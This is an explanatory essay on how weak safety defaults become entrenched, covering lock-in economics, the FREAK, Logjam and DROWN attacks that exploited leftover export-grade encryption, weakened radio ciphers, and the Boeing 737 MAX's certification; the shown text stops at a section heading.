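# How weak safety defaults become entrenched, and whether this happens with AI

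## What a safety default is and why a weak one can last

A safety default is the level of protection that a product, protocol or procedure has unless someone deliberately changes it. For example, suppose a manufacturer ships every home router with the administrator password "admin". Owners can choose a better password in the settings, but those who do nothing are left with one that any stranger can guess. This default is weak because the manufacturer could, at little cost, print a different random password on each router's label instead.

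A weak default is entrenched when it stays in use even though a better option exists and the original reason for it has gone or weakened. The router maker may have wanted one password that installers and telephone support staff could remember, when printing an individual label for each unit cost more. If labels have since become cheap and the next model still ships with "admin", something other than the original reason is keeping that password in use.

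Most of the theory about why a weak default can last comes from economists of the 1980s, who were writing about keyboards, video recorders and railway gauges rather than safety. They introduced the terms path dependence and lock-in. Path dependence means that today's choice depends on earlier choices and their order, as well as on the merits of today's options. Lock-in is the state in which no user or maker gains by switching to a better option alone. Both terms are now used in writing on AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, counts them among the social mechanisms likely to matter before or during the deployment of advanced systems.

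### What can hold a weak default in place

People often gain from using what others use. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of the railways it connects with use the same one. The best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used its history as a lesson for economists in how small early events can settle a later outcome.

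The inventor Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error so that its typebars, the metal bars that carry the letters, would jam less often. E. Remington and Sons began manufacturing the machine in 1873 and finished the layout, which became known as QWERTY. QWERTY had no great head start, since David estimates that the United States held not much more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival machines without typebars soon appeared. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, had a layout with ten letters in the home row that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too, even though better engineering was by then removing the jamming that Sholes had designed it to reduce.

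David's explanation centers on touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which typists learned from the start on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists knew its layout, and a layout was worth more to a typist if many offices used it, so each new user made QWERTY more valuable to the next. Manufacturers could fit different keys at little expense, but typists could not easily unlearn a skill, so machines came to fit the typists. Employers could have paid for retraining, but a retrained typist could take the new skill to another firm.

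Even people who all want a change may wait for one another. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) models an industry that could switch to a better standard. If the firms have identical preferences and complete information, they switch, because the first to move can work out that the rest will follow. Under incomplete information, the industry can stay with the old standard, which the paper calls "excess inertia", because a firm that switches alone may lose compatibility and gain nothing. The paper also examines how far communication can solve this problem. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studies gradual changes and finds that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. It also finds that an industry may switch too readily, stranding users of the old standard.

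A switching cost is the money, time, retraining or lost compatibility involved in leaving one option for another. Some of these costs apply even to a user who doesn't need to be compatible with anyone else. Suppose an old machine costs 14 per unit of output to buy and run, and a new one costs 12. A firm starting afresh buys the new one. A firm that already owns the old machine compares 12 with only the cost of keeping the old one running, perhaps 9, and keeps it. This is not a mistake as long as the 9 covers every cost. If the old machine also injures people and the firm does not pay for the injuries, the firm's calculation stays the same, but keeping the machine may be a mistake once the injuries are counted.

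Law can further favor old designs through grandfathering, which exempts existing products, or products that resemble them, from newer and stricter rules. For example, a building code may require safer wiring in new houses but not in existing ones. There are decent reasons for this, since owners complied with the rules of their day and rewiring every house at once would be very expensive. But the exemption also gives the old design an advantage over its successors. Suppose a new rule adds 3 to the cost of a product, and a manufacturer has a redesign that buyers value at 2 more than the old model. The redesign comes out 2 ahead if the rule covers both models, but 1 behind if the old model is exempt. A stricter rule for new designs then gives the manufacturer a stronger reason to keep selling the old one.

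The harm from a weak default may also fall on people who had no part in choosing it. An attacker may take over thousands of routers through their factory password and use them to flood a company's website with traffic. The owners notice little, but the company suffers the damage, even though it had no say in which routers they bought or which passwords the manufacturer set. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. An externality alone can explain why people might pick a weak default in the first place, and together with the gains from compatibility it can make the default very hard to remove.

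### Arthur's model with numbers

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned the effect of compatibility into a small model, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in the article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two options, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Each newcomer is equally likely to be of type R, with a taste for A, or of type S, with a taste for B. Newcomers cannot wait, they keep what they choose, and their benefit depends on how many people chose the same option before them. With simple numbers the benefits look like this:

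| Newcomer | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + number of A users | 8 + number of B users |
| Type S | 8 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

At first everyone follows taste, so A's lead rises by one with each R and falls by one with each S, like a running count of coin tosses. The online note *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows that a type S newcomer chooses A despite preferring B once A's lead exceeds the taste for B divided by the value of one extra user. Here that is 2 divided by 1, so the lead must exceed two. At exactly two the newcomer is indifferent, and we assume they follow taste.

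Suppose the first five arrivals are R, S, R, R and R. A now has four users and B has one, a lead of three. If the sixth arrival is of type S, A is worth 8 + 4 = 12 to them and B is worth 10 + 1 = 11. They choose A despite their own taste for B, which widens the lead, and every later arrival of either type does the same. Likewise, if B gets three ahead, every later arrival chooses B. One of the two eventually gets three ahead, which takes nine arrivals on average with these numbers. Each has an even chance at the start, but if the first arrival is an R, A's chance of taking the whole market rises to two in three.

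Neither option is better in this example, and an observer who knew everyone's tastes still could not predict which will win. Arthur also stressed that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo the result. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 for choosing B would have been enough to make the sixth arrival choose it. Once A has 104 users and B still has one, a type S newcomer would get 112 from A and 11 from B, so the subsidy has to exceed 101.

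Arthur's model does not include harm to outsiders. Suppose each use of A harms them by 5 and B does them no harm. The sixth arrival still compares 12 from A with 11 from B, and still takes A. Counting outsiders, A is worth 12 − 5 = 7 and B is worth 11, so the choice loses 4. Lock-in that did users no harm now causes a steady loss to other people. Newcomers don't count the harm to outsiders, so they would choose A even if it were 500.

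A charge of 5 on each new use of A would make newcomers take the harm to outsiders into account, but its effect depends on timing. If a government levies it from the first arrival, type R gets 5 from A and 8 from B, type S gets 3 from A and 10 from B, and everybody chooses B. If the government waits until A leads by eight, the charge changes nobody's choice, because even a type S newcomer still gets one more from A than from B after paying. By then, even a newcomer who cared about outsiders as much as about themselves would choose A, because the gains from compatibility have outgrown the harm. Acting at the start could have made the safe option the default at very little cost.

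Arthur noted that the two options can share the market if the benefit of extra users levels off. He also thought that the most common case in practice differs from his model. In that case, people adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time conditions change, users and surrounding equipment have adapted to it. His examples were the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. This is the case in the paper most similar to an entrenched safety default, because people had a reason for the original choice.

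### How often lock-in is a real mistake

Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, have long argued that harmful lock-in is mostly a theoretical concern. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) challenges the central example, QWERTY. David had compared QWERTY with the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s, relying on US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis examined typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior and concluded that it is about as good as any alternative.

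*Typing Errors*, published in Reason in 1996, gives reasons to doubt the Navy study. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen 75 per cent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists, retrained on QWERTY, improved by 28 per cent from 29 words a minute. But the Navy's report measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. This raised the QWERTY group's measured starting speed and lowered its final speed. The change to the starting speed alone cut the group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, had also run the Navy experiment himself, according to Earle Strong, a professor who later carried out a keyboard test for the US government.

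So the best-known evidence for a superior keyboard is poor, though one may still exist. Some laboratory work also favours the sceptics. The Jane Takes On History blog post *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a second-hand source, describes a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stay with an inferior product and found none.

The theoretical objection is more useful here. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three situations that they said other writers had conflated. An early choice can persist and do no harm. It can turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Or people can end up with the worse option even though a better one was feasible, which Liebowitz and Margolis called third-degree path dependence. Only the third situation involves an error that anyone could have corrected, and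 they argued that it requires very restrictive conditions. Somebody must know that the other option is better and yet fail to make money by organising the switch.

Liebowitz and Margolis illustrated the point with a second example of Arthur's, in which option A is worth 10 to its first adopter and option B only 4, but B becomes the better choice once enough people have joined. In Arthur's version, everyone chooses A. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that B might have an owner. If both options had owners and 100 adopters were expected, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract the early ones, compared with 1,450 for A's owner, so B would win.

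David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this reasoning circular because it takes the absence of a private remedy as proof that nothing needed remedying. What benefits one firm, given what the others do, can differ from what would benefit them all. David also asked why the burden of proof should lie only with those who doubt that markets end up near the best outcome, when the QWERTY sceptics had never shown that markets do. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong support for the view that QWERTY's course was path dependent. That finding concerns how the layout won and leaves open whether it is worse than the alternatives. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argued that David's article had entrenched misconceptions in many readers' minds.

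Liebowitz and Margolis describe a remedy in which a technology's owner subsidises early users and expects to recover the money from later ones, who will pay because they benefit. This can fail for safety, because the people who benefit may not be customers. A company whose website goes down under traffic from other people's routers is not a customer for those routers, so a manufacturer with a safer model has no easy way to collect from it. Many protocols also have no owner who could finance a switch. Still, the sceptics are right that a weak default's survival does not prove it is entrenched. It may be a sensible compromise, or a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. Anyone who calls it entrenched has to show that a better option existed and was worth the cost of changing.

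### Four questions to ask of any case

1. Was better protection available? Somebody must have been able to supply it at the time, at a bearable cost, and the people making the decision must have been able to know about it. Otherwise the outcome is regrettable, but Liebowitz and Margolis would be right to deny that it was an error.
2. Who imposed or chose the weak default? In Arthur's model nobody chooses the final outcome, and so nobody can simply reverse it. A law that forbids the export of strong encryption has an identifiable author, who can repeal it. Repeal does not by itself remove the weak version from products already in use.
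3. Did it outlast its reason? QWERTY did, if David is right about the jamming typebars. Where the reason still holds, the default may be weak without being entrenched.
4. Who would pay for the change, and who bears the harm? If they are the same people, they have a motive to act, and the likely obstacles are ignorance, switching costs and waiting for one another. If they are different people, those who could make the change may know exactly what is wrong and still have no reason to spend money on it, until a regulator, a court or a large customer gives them one.

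## Export-grade encryption on the web and in radios

In the 1990s, US export rules forced companies to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad. The web's security protocols included the weakened versions so an American website could still serve a foreign browser. The government lifted most of the rules in January 2000, but the weak options stayed in the software. In 2015 and 2016, researchers used them in three attacks, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, which worked against modern browsers and a large share of web servers.

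### What the export rules demanded

Encryption uses a secret number, called a key, to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can recover the text. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and intelligence agencies, and US law listed encryption products as munitions until 1996. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a report from the US think tank New America that argues against new limits on encryption, traces the history of the export rules. In 1994 the rules counted any key longer than 40 bits as strong. The State Department refused most requests to export software with longer keys, though it was more lenient with products that protected financial information. The purpose was to delay the spread of encryption that US intelligence agencies could not break.

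A 40-bit key is a string of 40 zeros and ones, so there are 2^40 possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. Each additional bit doubles that number. For *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) wrote a program that tested 515 million keys a second on one graphics card. At that speed, one card could test every 40-bit key in about 36 minutes. It would need more than four years for 56-bit keys and about 2 × 10^22 years for 128-bit keys.

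These figures apply to symmetric encryption, in which both sides use the same key. The web also relies on RSA, which uses a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. This is easy for a small number such as 3,233, which is 53 × 61. Factoring a long number is hard, but much easier than trying every possible key, so RSA needs far longer keys than symmetric encryption. The export versions capped RSA keys at 512 bits. Researchers first factored an RSA key of that size in 1999.

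The rules also affected Americans. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate versions for foreign markets, with weak encryption or none, but many smaller companies could not afford two versions and might sell the weak one to everybody. Some of the law's distinctions were odd. When an engineer named Phil Karn asked whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk of the code printed in it, the State Department let him export the book freely but placed the disk under strict controls.

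By the end of the decade, the rules did little to serve their original purpose. A George Washington University study from June 1999, cited by Kehl and colleagues, counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and found the products about as good, on average, as American ones. The government had already loosened the rules, moving commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and allowing exports of 56-bit products without a license in 1998. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove nearly all restrictions on retail products of any key length, and the new regulations followed in January 2000.

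### How the weak options entered the web

When a browser shows an address that begins with "https", it is using a protocol called Transport Layer Security, or TLS. The company Netscape designed TLS's predecessor, the Secure Sockets Layer or SSL, in the mid-1990s. Both protocols have to work between browsers and servers of different ages and makers, so each connection opens with a negotiation, the handshake:

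1. The browser sends a random number and a list of the cipher suites it supports. A cipher suite is a named combination of encryption methods.
2. The server picks one suite from the list. It sends back its choice, another random number and a certificate, which contains its public key and vouches for its identity.
3. The two sides establish a shared secret. With RSA, the browser invents the secret, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it.
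4. Both sides derive their encryption keys from the secret. Each then sends a code computed from all the messages it has seen, and if the codes do not match, somebody has tampered with the handshake and the connection ends.

SSL 3.0 (1996) and TLS 1.0 (1999) included export suites alongside the strong ones. In an export RSA suite, the server sends one extra message containing a temporary 512-bit public key, which it signs with its long-term key. The browser then encrypts the secret with the short key.

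After 2000 nobody needed these suites to comply with the law, and the next version of the standard, TLS 1.1, deprecated them. Mainstream browsers stopped offering them. But the software libraries that browsers and servers use to run TLS kept the code, and many servers kept the suites switched on. Some programs still depended on export mode, according to *FREAK Attack*, a blog post from CITP, Princeton's center for technology policy. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, a 2016 talk, Adrian recalled that people who ran servers were generally advised to support every cipher for compatibility.

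That advice was reasonable. The handshake should settle on the strongest suite that both sides support, so a weak option on the server should make no difference to a visitor with a good browser. Keeping the export suites therefore appeared harmless, while removing them might turn away a few visitors with old software.

The advice fails if an attacker can interfere with the negotiation. In a downgrade attack, someone who controls part of the network between browser and server, such as the owner of a café's wireless router, alters the handshake so that the two sides use weaker protection than they would have chosen. The codes in the last step are meant to detect such changes, but each side computes its code with keys derived from the shared secret. An attacker who weakens the exchange enough to learn the secret before the handshake ends can therefore forge the codes.

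### FREAK

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, a paper they first presented in 2015, describe how they found the first of the three attacks. They built a tool that connects to a TLS library and deliberately sends handshake messages in the wrong order, leaves some out or repeats others. A correct library should break off the connection. The team tested eight libraries and found serious flaws in six. One flaw led to FREAK, short for "factoring RSA export keys", which works like this:

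1. The browser asks for an ordinary RSA connection. The attacker intercepts the request and asks the server for an export RSA connection instead, passing on the browser's random number.
2. The server, which still supports export RSA, replies with a temporary 512-bit key and a valid signature.
3. The attacker tells the browser that the server has agreed to ordinary RSA, and forwards the signed short key.
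4. An ordinary RSA handshake has no such message, so the browser ought to reject it. Instead, the faulty browsers accepted the short key and used it in place of the long one in the certificate.
5. The browser encrypts the shared secret with the short key. The attacker, who has factored that key, reads the secret, forges the final codes and can now read or change everything that passes.

The user saw a normal secure connection. Creating RSA keys takes computing time, so many servers made one temporary key and reused it until they restarted, typically days later. An attacker therefore didn't have to factor the key during the handshake, but could fetch it in advance, factor it and then impersonate the website until the server changed it. Princeton CITP estimated that this took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing.

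Estimates of how many servers were vulnerable depend on which servers are counted. Beurdouche and colleagues report an internet-wide scan in which more than 25 per cent of all HTTPS servers still supported export RSA. Adrian puts the figure at 36.7 per cent of servers with browser-trusted certificates on 3 March 2015, the day of the disclosure. Princeton CITP reported that about 12 per cent of popular sites were vulnerable, including the public website of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that breaks foreign codes.

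Vulnerable browsers were also common. Most mobile and desktop browsers, including versions of Chrome, Safari, Opera and Internet Explorer, used the faulty libraries. In the days after the disclosure, the researchers tested visitors to their website and found that 18 per cent of 1.2 million page loads came from vulnerable software. This figure is rough, because people who visit such a site are not typical and many browsers were being patched at the time. About 7 per cent of the vulnerable visitors appeared to use Firefox, whose own library did not have the flaw. Adrian suggests that other programs on these computers, such as antivirus software, were probably intercepting the secure connections and had the flaw themselves. Tests confirmed this for one antivirus product.

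### Logjam

A bug in browsers made FREAK possible. Logjam, which researchers disclosed in May 2015, works even if every program follows the TLS 1.0 to 1.2 standards. It attacks Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the main alternative to RSA for establishing a shared secret.

A example with small numbers shows how Diffie-Hellman works. The server and the browser publicly agree on a prime, say 23, and a base, 5. The server secretly picks 7, computes 5^7, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The browser secretly picks 3, does the same calculation with it and sends 10. The server then raises 10 to the power 7, and the browser raises 17 to the power 3. When they divide by 23, both get the remainder 14, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 17 and 10, but needs one of the secret exponents to compute 14. Recovering an exponent from its remainder is called computing a discrete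 logarithm, and it is very hard when the prime is long.

Export Diffie-Hellman uses a prime of at most 512 bits. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains how an attacker can force a connection to use it. The attacker changes the browser's request from ordinary to export Diffie-Hellman, and the server sends a signed message with a 512-bit prime. The attacker then rewrites the server's reply so that it names the ordinary cipher suite, and forwards the signed message unchanged. The browser cannot tell that the server is in export mode, because the signed message has the same form as in an ordinary exchange and the signature does not cover the name of the cipher suite. The browser could refuse short primes, but at the time there was no reason to expect any.

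The attacker then has to compute a discrete logarithm before the browser gives up. This is easier because most servers used the same few primes. In the example with 23 and 5, an eavesdropper could list the first 22 powers of 5 with their remainders, then look up 17 to find the exponent 7. Making the list takes some work, but it can then be used to break every later exchange that uses 23 and 5, whoever the parties are.

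A full list is impossible for a 512-bit prime, but the best known method, the number field sieve, has a similar structure. Its first three stages depend only on the prime and produce a large database of logarithms. The last stage breaks a particular exchange by expressing its number in terms of the database. Adrian and colleagues spent seven days on the first three stages for each prime, using between 2,000 and 3,000 processor cores for part of that time. After that, each connection took about 70 seconds to break. By 2017, better software and hardware had cut the first three stages to about two days.

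Server operators could generate their own primes, but most used the ones that came with their software, because making a suitable prime takes a lot of computation and experts considered it safe to reuse a good one. One 512-bit prime, written into many versions of the Apache web server, was used by 82 per cent of the popular sites that supported export Diffie-Hellman. A second, the default in an Apache add-on, was used by another 10 per cent. Two weeks of preparation therefore covered 92 per cent of the vulnerable sites. The researchers' scan found about 45,100 vulnerable sites. If each had used its own prime, preparing for all of them would have taken more than 860 years on the same machines.

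Seventy seconds is longer than many browsers wait, but an attacker could keep Firefox, for instance, waiting indefinitely by sending a certain kind of warning message that restarted its timer. Some servers also reused their secret exponent, and Microsoft's library kept the same one for two hours. An attacker could compute the exponent once and then break later connections immediately while the server reused it.

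The vulnerable sites made up 8.4 per cent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains. Among all servers with browser-trusted certificates, the share was 3.4 per cent. Both shares are well below those for FREAK.

The same paper also reported a weakness unrelated to the law. Many servers shared primes of 1,024 bits, a length still considered secure. Adrian and colleagues estimated that special hardware costing roughly $13 million could do the preparation for one such prime in a year. They called their estimates crude, and in 2015 they had put the cost in the hundreds of millions. Preparation for one 1,024-bit prime would have let an eavesdropper decrypt connections to 18 per cent of popular HTTPS sites without interfering in the handshake. Preparation for a second would have let the eavesdropper decrypt traffic on 66 per cent of a common type of virtual private network, which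 companies use to connect their offices securely. Most of these networks used that prime even when the researchers' scanner offered them a stronger one.

### DROWN

Researchers found severe flaws in Netscape's SSL 2.0 almost immediately, and SSL 3.0 replaced it in 1996 after about a year of use. Twenty years later, 17 per cent of HTTPS servers still supported SSL 2.0, as did 28 per cent of the servers that relay email on the standard port. In their conference slides, Aviram and colleagues described the common view that SSL 2.0 was better than no encryption. This made some sense for email, since a mail server that cannot agree on encryption often sends the message without any. Modern browsers would not use SSL 2.0, so people did not expect it to affect them.

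Aviram and colleagues showed that it did. DROWN breaks a modern TLS connection although the victim's browser never uses SSL 2.0. It is enough that some server accepts SSL 2.0 with the same RSA key that protects the TLS connection. The attack adapts a method that the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998:

1. The attacker records about 1,000 TLS connections in which a browser encrypted the shared secret with the server's RSA key.
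2. The attacker alters one of the recorded secrets and submits it to the server over SSL 2.0, requesting an export cipher. RSA allows someone to multiply an encrypted number by a chosen factor without knowing the number.
3. The server decrypts the altered secret, takes an encryption key from it and at once sends a message encrypted with that key. Under the export cipher only 40 bits of the key are secret, so the attacker can find them by trying every possibility.
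4. If the altered secret has the right format, two attempts give the same 40 bits. If not, the server makes up new random bits each time. So by submitting each version twice, the attacker learns whether the format was right and, if it was, some of the hidden digits.
5. After about 40,000 connections, the attacker has pieced together the whole secret of one of the recorded connections.

In step 4, the server makes up random bits as a standard defense against Bleichenbacher's original attack. This defense would have worked with 128 secret bits, because the attacker could not have found the bits to compare.

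The team carried out the whole attack in under eight hours on rented Amazon computers, for $440. An attacker decrypts only about one in every 1,000 recorded connections, but one may be enough to take over an account, because a browser sends the same password or login cookie again and again.

According to their scans, 33 per cent of all HTTPS servers and 22 per cent of those with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable. The first figure is about twice the share of HTTPS servers that supported SSL 2.0, because many organizations used one RSA key for several machines. A company could expose a correctly configured website by using the same key on an old mail server.

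Two flaws in OpenSSL, the library that many web servers use, made servers more vulnerable. In 2010 its developers tried to disable SSL 2.0 by default by removing its cipher suites from the list that servers offer. But they left the protocol's code in place, and a bug let clients choose a suite that the server had not offered, so an attacker could still use SSL 2.0 when administrators might believe it was off. The second flaw, present from at least 1998 until March 2015, allowed a much faster version of the attack, which took less than a minute on one ordinary processor and worked against 26 per cent of HTTPS servers.

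### What removed the weak options

After FREAK, support for export RSA among servers with trusted certificates fell from 36.7 per cent on 3 March 2015 to 6.5 per cent a week later and 1.8 per cent by 25 March 2016, according to Adrian's scans. The makers of the affected libraries patched them during 2015, and after Logjam the main browsers began to reject short Diffie-Hellman primes.

The export suites were an entrenched default, but by 2015 there was no real lock-in on the servers. Unlike the firms in Farrell and Saloner's model, a website could drop export RSA without waiting for anyone else. Hardly any of its visitors can have needed the old suites, or operators would not have dropped them within a week. Operators had kept the suites because they thought them harmless, or did not think about them at all.

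SSL 2.0 disappeared more slowly. Between 1 March 2016, when DROWN was disclosed, and 26 March, the vulnerable share of all HTTPS servers fell only from 33 to 28 per cent, and the share among servers with trusted certificates fell from 22 to 16 per cent. One likely reason is that website owners had to find every machine with the same key, including mail servers that another department might run. OpenSSL responded by releasing a version that made it impossible to configure a server to be vulnerable to DROWN, which protected people who installed it whether or not they understood the problem.

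TLS 1.3, which the internet's standards body published in 2018, removed much of what the attacks relied on. It has no RSA key exchange for a FREAK attacker to weaken, and therefore no encrypted secret for a DROWN attacker to record. It also restricts Diffie-Hellman to a few groups that are large enough to resist known methods for a long time, so servers can still share primes for convenience without using weak ones.

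However, a new version does not protect a server that still runs the old ones. Aviram and colleagues cite earlier work by Tibor Jager and others showing that a Bleichenbacher-type attack could work against the proposed TLS 1.3 if a server used the same certificate for older versions. TLS 1.3 fully solves the problem only if operators also disable older versions or use separate keys for them.

Aviram and colleagues also explain why removal tended to come late. Software makers value compatibility and usually give it up only when somebody demonstrates a practical attack. With encryption, the first sign of weakness often comes years before anyone can exploit it. Researchers factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999, and by 2015 anyone could do it for about $100. By waiting for a practical attack, software makers kept supporting weak keys until nearly everybody could break them.

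### How much of the blame belongs to the law

Kehl and colleagues call FREAK and Logjam a direct result of the decision to split encryption into domestic and export grades. Adrian likewise argued that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before SSL 3.0 was designed. Critics of the rules could also point out that the NSA's own website was vulnerable. But software developers and server operators had fifteen years in which they could legally have removed the export suites.

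| Attack | Without the export rules | With bug-free software | With the old options deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | No 512-bit key to send | Browser rejects the short key | Server cannot send a short key |
| Logjam | No 512-bit primes in export suites | Attack still works | Server cannot send a short prime |
| DROWN | No 40-bit keys to search | Works where SSL 2.0 is on | No SSL 2.0 server to query |

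Bugs were the least important of the three causes. Correct software would have stopped FREAK and reduced the number of servers open to DROWN, but it would not have stopped Logjam. Even the fast version of DROWN, which relied on bugs in OpenSSL, was partly a result of export law. SSL 2.0 sends part of the key unencrypted so that export ciphers have only 40 secret bits, and one of the bugs was that OpenSSL accepted unencrypted key parts for strong ciphers too.

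The law was a necessary part of all three attacks, but it does not explain everything that was wrong with TLS. The tests that uncovered FREAK also showed that programs using the Java library would accept a server that skipped the key exchange. An attacker could pose as any website to such a program without breaking a key, and export rules played no part in this flaw. No law required the 1,024-bit primes either. Software makers and operators settled on a few of them for convenience.

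The danger was foreseeable. In a 1996 analysis of SSL 3.0, David Wagner and Bruce Schneier described an attack that confuses one cipher suite with another, much as Logjam does. They also expected their attacks on SSL 2.0 to become irrelevant in the long term, once servers stopped accepting that version.

Who deserves the most blame depends on the date. In 1998 a foreign customer had weak encryption because US law kept the strong version from being sold to them, so the law was almost wholly to blame. In 2015 a visitor to an ordinary website was at risk mainly because library developers and server operators had not deleted options that no longer had any legal purpose. The people who wrote the rules still bear some responsibility, because a mandated weakness is easy to add to a shared standard and hard to remove from every copy. But repeal had made removal possible, and the week after FREAK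 showed that it could take little effort. Operators had lacked a reason to act, because leaving the server's list of ciphers alone did them no obvious harm. The people at risk were visitors, who could not see the list.

### Radio ciphers with a hidden weakness

The export suites were public. Their names included the word "export", the specification gave their key lengths, and any administrator who checked could turn them off. But buyers could not see the weakness in two radio ciphers from the 1990s, GEA-1 and TEA1. GEA-1 encrypted data between mobile phones and networks that used GPRS, an early mobile internet service. TEA1 is one of the ciphers for TETRA, a radio standard used by police forces, emergency services and industrial companies, among others. The designers kept both ciphers secret, so buyers knew the key length but could not check how much protection it gave.

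In 2021 Christof Beierle and colleagues reported that GEA-1 was much weaker than its key length implied. In 2023 researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue published TETRA:BURST, a set of flaws in TETRA. One is that TEA1 reduces its key to a much shorter one before using it. This is like a lock with a ten-digit combination that checks only the first four digits. The owner believes there are ten billion combinations, but a thief who knows how the lock works has to try at most 10,000. As on the web, the likely reason for both weaknesses is that manufacturers wanted ciphers that the authorities would let them export.

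Secrecy removes some of the ways a weak default can end. On the web, experts could tell from the key length alone that export suites were weak, and researchers could scan millions of servers to see who still used them. With a secret cipher, somebody first has to obtain the design and analyze it, and until then even a careful buyer has no grounds for demanding something better. The designers know about the weakness, and the agencies that asked for it may too, but neither has much reason to disclose it. Outsiders also cannot count the affected radios by scanning the internet.

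Encryption is also harder to replace in radios than on the web. A website could drop export RSA by editing a configuration file. A radio network needs a new cipher in its base stations and in every handset, and some handsets may need new hardware. If the operator turns off the old cipher before every handset has changed, the old ones lose encryption or stop working on the network. While the old cipher stays on, the operator has to guard against the same kind of downgrade that made the export suites dangerous.

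## The Boeing 737 MAX: an old certificate and a promise of no new training

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amended version of a 1967 aircraft. Boeing had obtained an exception from a modern rule on cockpit warnings, and had told customers that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after new flight-control software responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. The old certificate explains why the warnings were outdated, but the problems with the software had more to do with the training promise.

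### How an old certificate can cover a new aircraft

Before airlines can fly a new design, the FAA must issue a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety rules. A manufacturer that later changes the design can usually apply to amend the certificate. It needs a new one only if the FAA finds the change so extensive that it requires checking substantially the whole design again, according to *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2026) in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737.

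Safety rules change over the decades, so the FAA also has to decide which version a changed aircraft must meet. An earlier wording of the regulation, included in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), generally let the applicant choose between the rules named in the old certificate and the current ones. The FAA tightened the regulation in 2000. In *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), it pointed to a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to earlier ones.

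The result is the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101. An applicant has to meet the rules in force on the date of the application, but the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2026) lists three exceptions under which an older version will do:

1. The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
2. The FAA finds that the change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question.
3. The change does affect that part, but meeting the new rule would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical.

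Even without an exception, the manufacturer does not have to prove the whole aircraft safe again. It evaluates only the change and its effects, as the FAA explained in a 2013 notice, also titled *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. This is sensible for a new galley or radio, since rechecking an unchanged wing would cost a lot and reveal little. It is less obviously sensible for an aircraft with many changes that affect one another.

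### The warning system the 737 did not need

One of the newer rules, 14 CFR 25.1322, covers the alerts that tell pilots something has failed. An alert must get their attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, and the system must prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. Most new airliner designs since 1982 have handled alerts with an Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System (EICAS) or an equivalent. An EICAS displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first.

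The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how the MAX avoided this requirement. In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a significant change, which ruled out the first exception for the aircraft as a whole. Boeing could not easily claim the second exception for the alerts either. In a June 2012 presentation, it acknowledged that many of the alerts were new or revised and that the 737's method of alerting would not comply with the latest rule.

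That left the third exception. The presentation proposed arguing that compliance was impractical because its cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety. It suggested asking Boeing's finance staff how to structure the "cost story", and warned that full compliance would endanger the schedule and significantly affect pilot training. The FAA accepted the argument. In 2020 the 737 was still the only airliner family Boeing offered without an EICAS.

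A completely new aircraft would not have qualified for this exception, so this form of grandfathering made it cheaper for Boeing to keep modifying the 737.

### A million dollars per aircraft

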